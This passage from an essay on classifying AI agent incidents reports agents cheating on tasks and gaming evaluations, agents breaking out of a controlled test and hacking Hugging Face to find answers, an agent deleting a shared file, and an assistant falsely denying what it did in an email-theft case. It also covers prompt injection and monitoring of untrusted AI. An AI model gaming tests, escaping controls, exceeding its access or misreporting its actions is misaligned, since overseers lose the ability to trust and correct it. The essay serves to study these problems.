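Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a developer's name is a poor guide to how its agents behave. The large gaps between models are probably real, at least for these scenarios, but the small ones may not be. Each model must have had more than 125 runs, the number that one variant per scenario would give, because Sol's 1.1% isn't a multiple of 0.8% (one cheat in 125 runs). Even so, Astra's lead over Sol could depend on very few runs.

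Gray Swan wrote the scenarios and gives each one equal weight, so the scores don't show how often an agent cheats in a company's daily work. It also sensibly keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this means outsiders can't judge whether the tasks were fair. "Cheating" is a broad category here. The agent that deleted the shared file may have been careless rather than dishonest, in which case Shah and colleagues would call the deletion a mistake.

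It can also be hard to tell whether an agent cheated. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable, and builds known shortcuts into tasks so that a program can detect their use. Testing agents one at a time may also understate how often they cheat, because Vaid found that agents that rarely cheated alone cheated most of the time after seeing a teammate do it.

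Cawley (2026) makes the case for taking this cheating seriously in the headline, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. InternetUA cites some support for this, an Anthropic study from August in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misaligned behaviour. The tracker doesn't test that link.

It could, however, help show whether models that resist attacks also behave better when no one is attacking them, which attack records can't show. For three recent models, Gray Swan's front page lists both the cheating rate and the success rate of attempts to get help with chemical weapons. Astra has the lowest rate on both measures (0.8% and 1.4%), followed by Sol (1.1% and 2.3%) and Gemini 4 Neon (8.0% and 5.7%). This is weak evidence, because two unrelated rankings of three models would match by chance one time in six, and two of these models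 come from the same developer. Comparing all the models that have both scores would be a far better test.

### One classification or two?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. The incident was reward hacking from OpenAI's perspective and an intrusion from Hugging Face's. If security and alignment researchers kept separate records, each group could easily record only part of what happened.

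There are other good arguments for a shared classification. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* describes prompt attacks as "adversarial misalignment", because a successful one makes a model violate the norms its developer tried to teach it. The defences also overlap. Shah and colleagues propose treating a possibly misaligned AI as an untrusted insider and limiting it with access controls and monitoring, which come from computer security. Those measures could stop a harmful action even if nobody knew whether it originated with an attacker or the model itself.

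Misalignment and misuse are worth classifying separately because fixing one problem can worsen the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A model that follows its users' wishes more faithfully will also follow a criminal's wishes more faithfully. They think this trade-off is avoidable in principle, but a combined incident count could hide it. If misalignment incidents fell from 50 to 20 while misuse incidents rose from 50 to 80, the total would stay at 100.

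A combined list would also consist mostly of attacks, because researchers publish those. Microsoft's revision shows that attacks can quickly dominate a scheme that originally covered both.

The best compromise is probably to use the same mechanism names for incidents with and without an attacker, and to record the source of the goal separately. Damianakis and Psounis do something similar for prompt injection, classifying each text by how it works on the model and leaving the attacker's goal and the delivery route out of the classification. The email theft and a case where an assistant obeys a stray sentence in a harmless memo could then share the entry "treats data as instructions", even though their causes differ.

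The Agent Incident Registry comes close to this because Kumar and colleagues label the trigger separately from the outcome, but their scheme has no field for whether the agent did more than the attacker asked. In the hidden-email case, that field would contain the assistant's false denial, which is the part of the record most worth following up.
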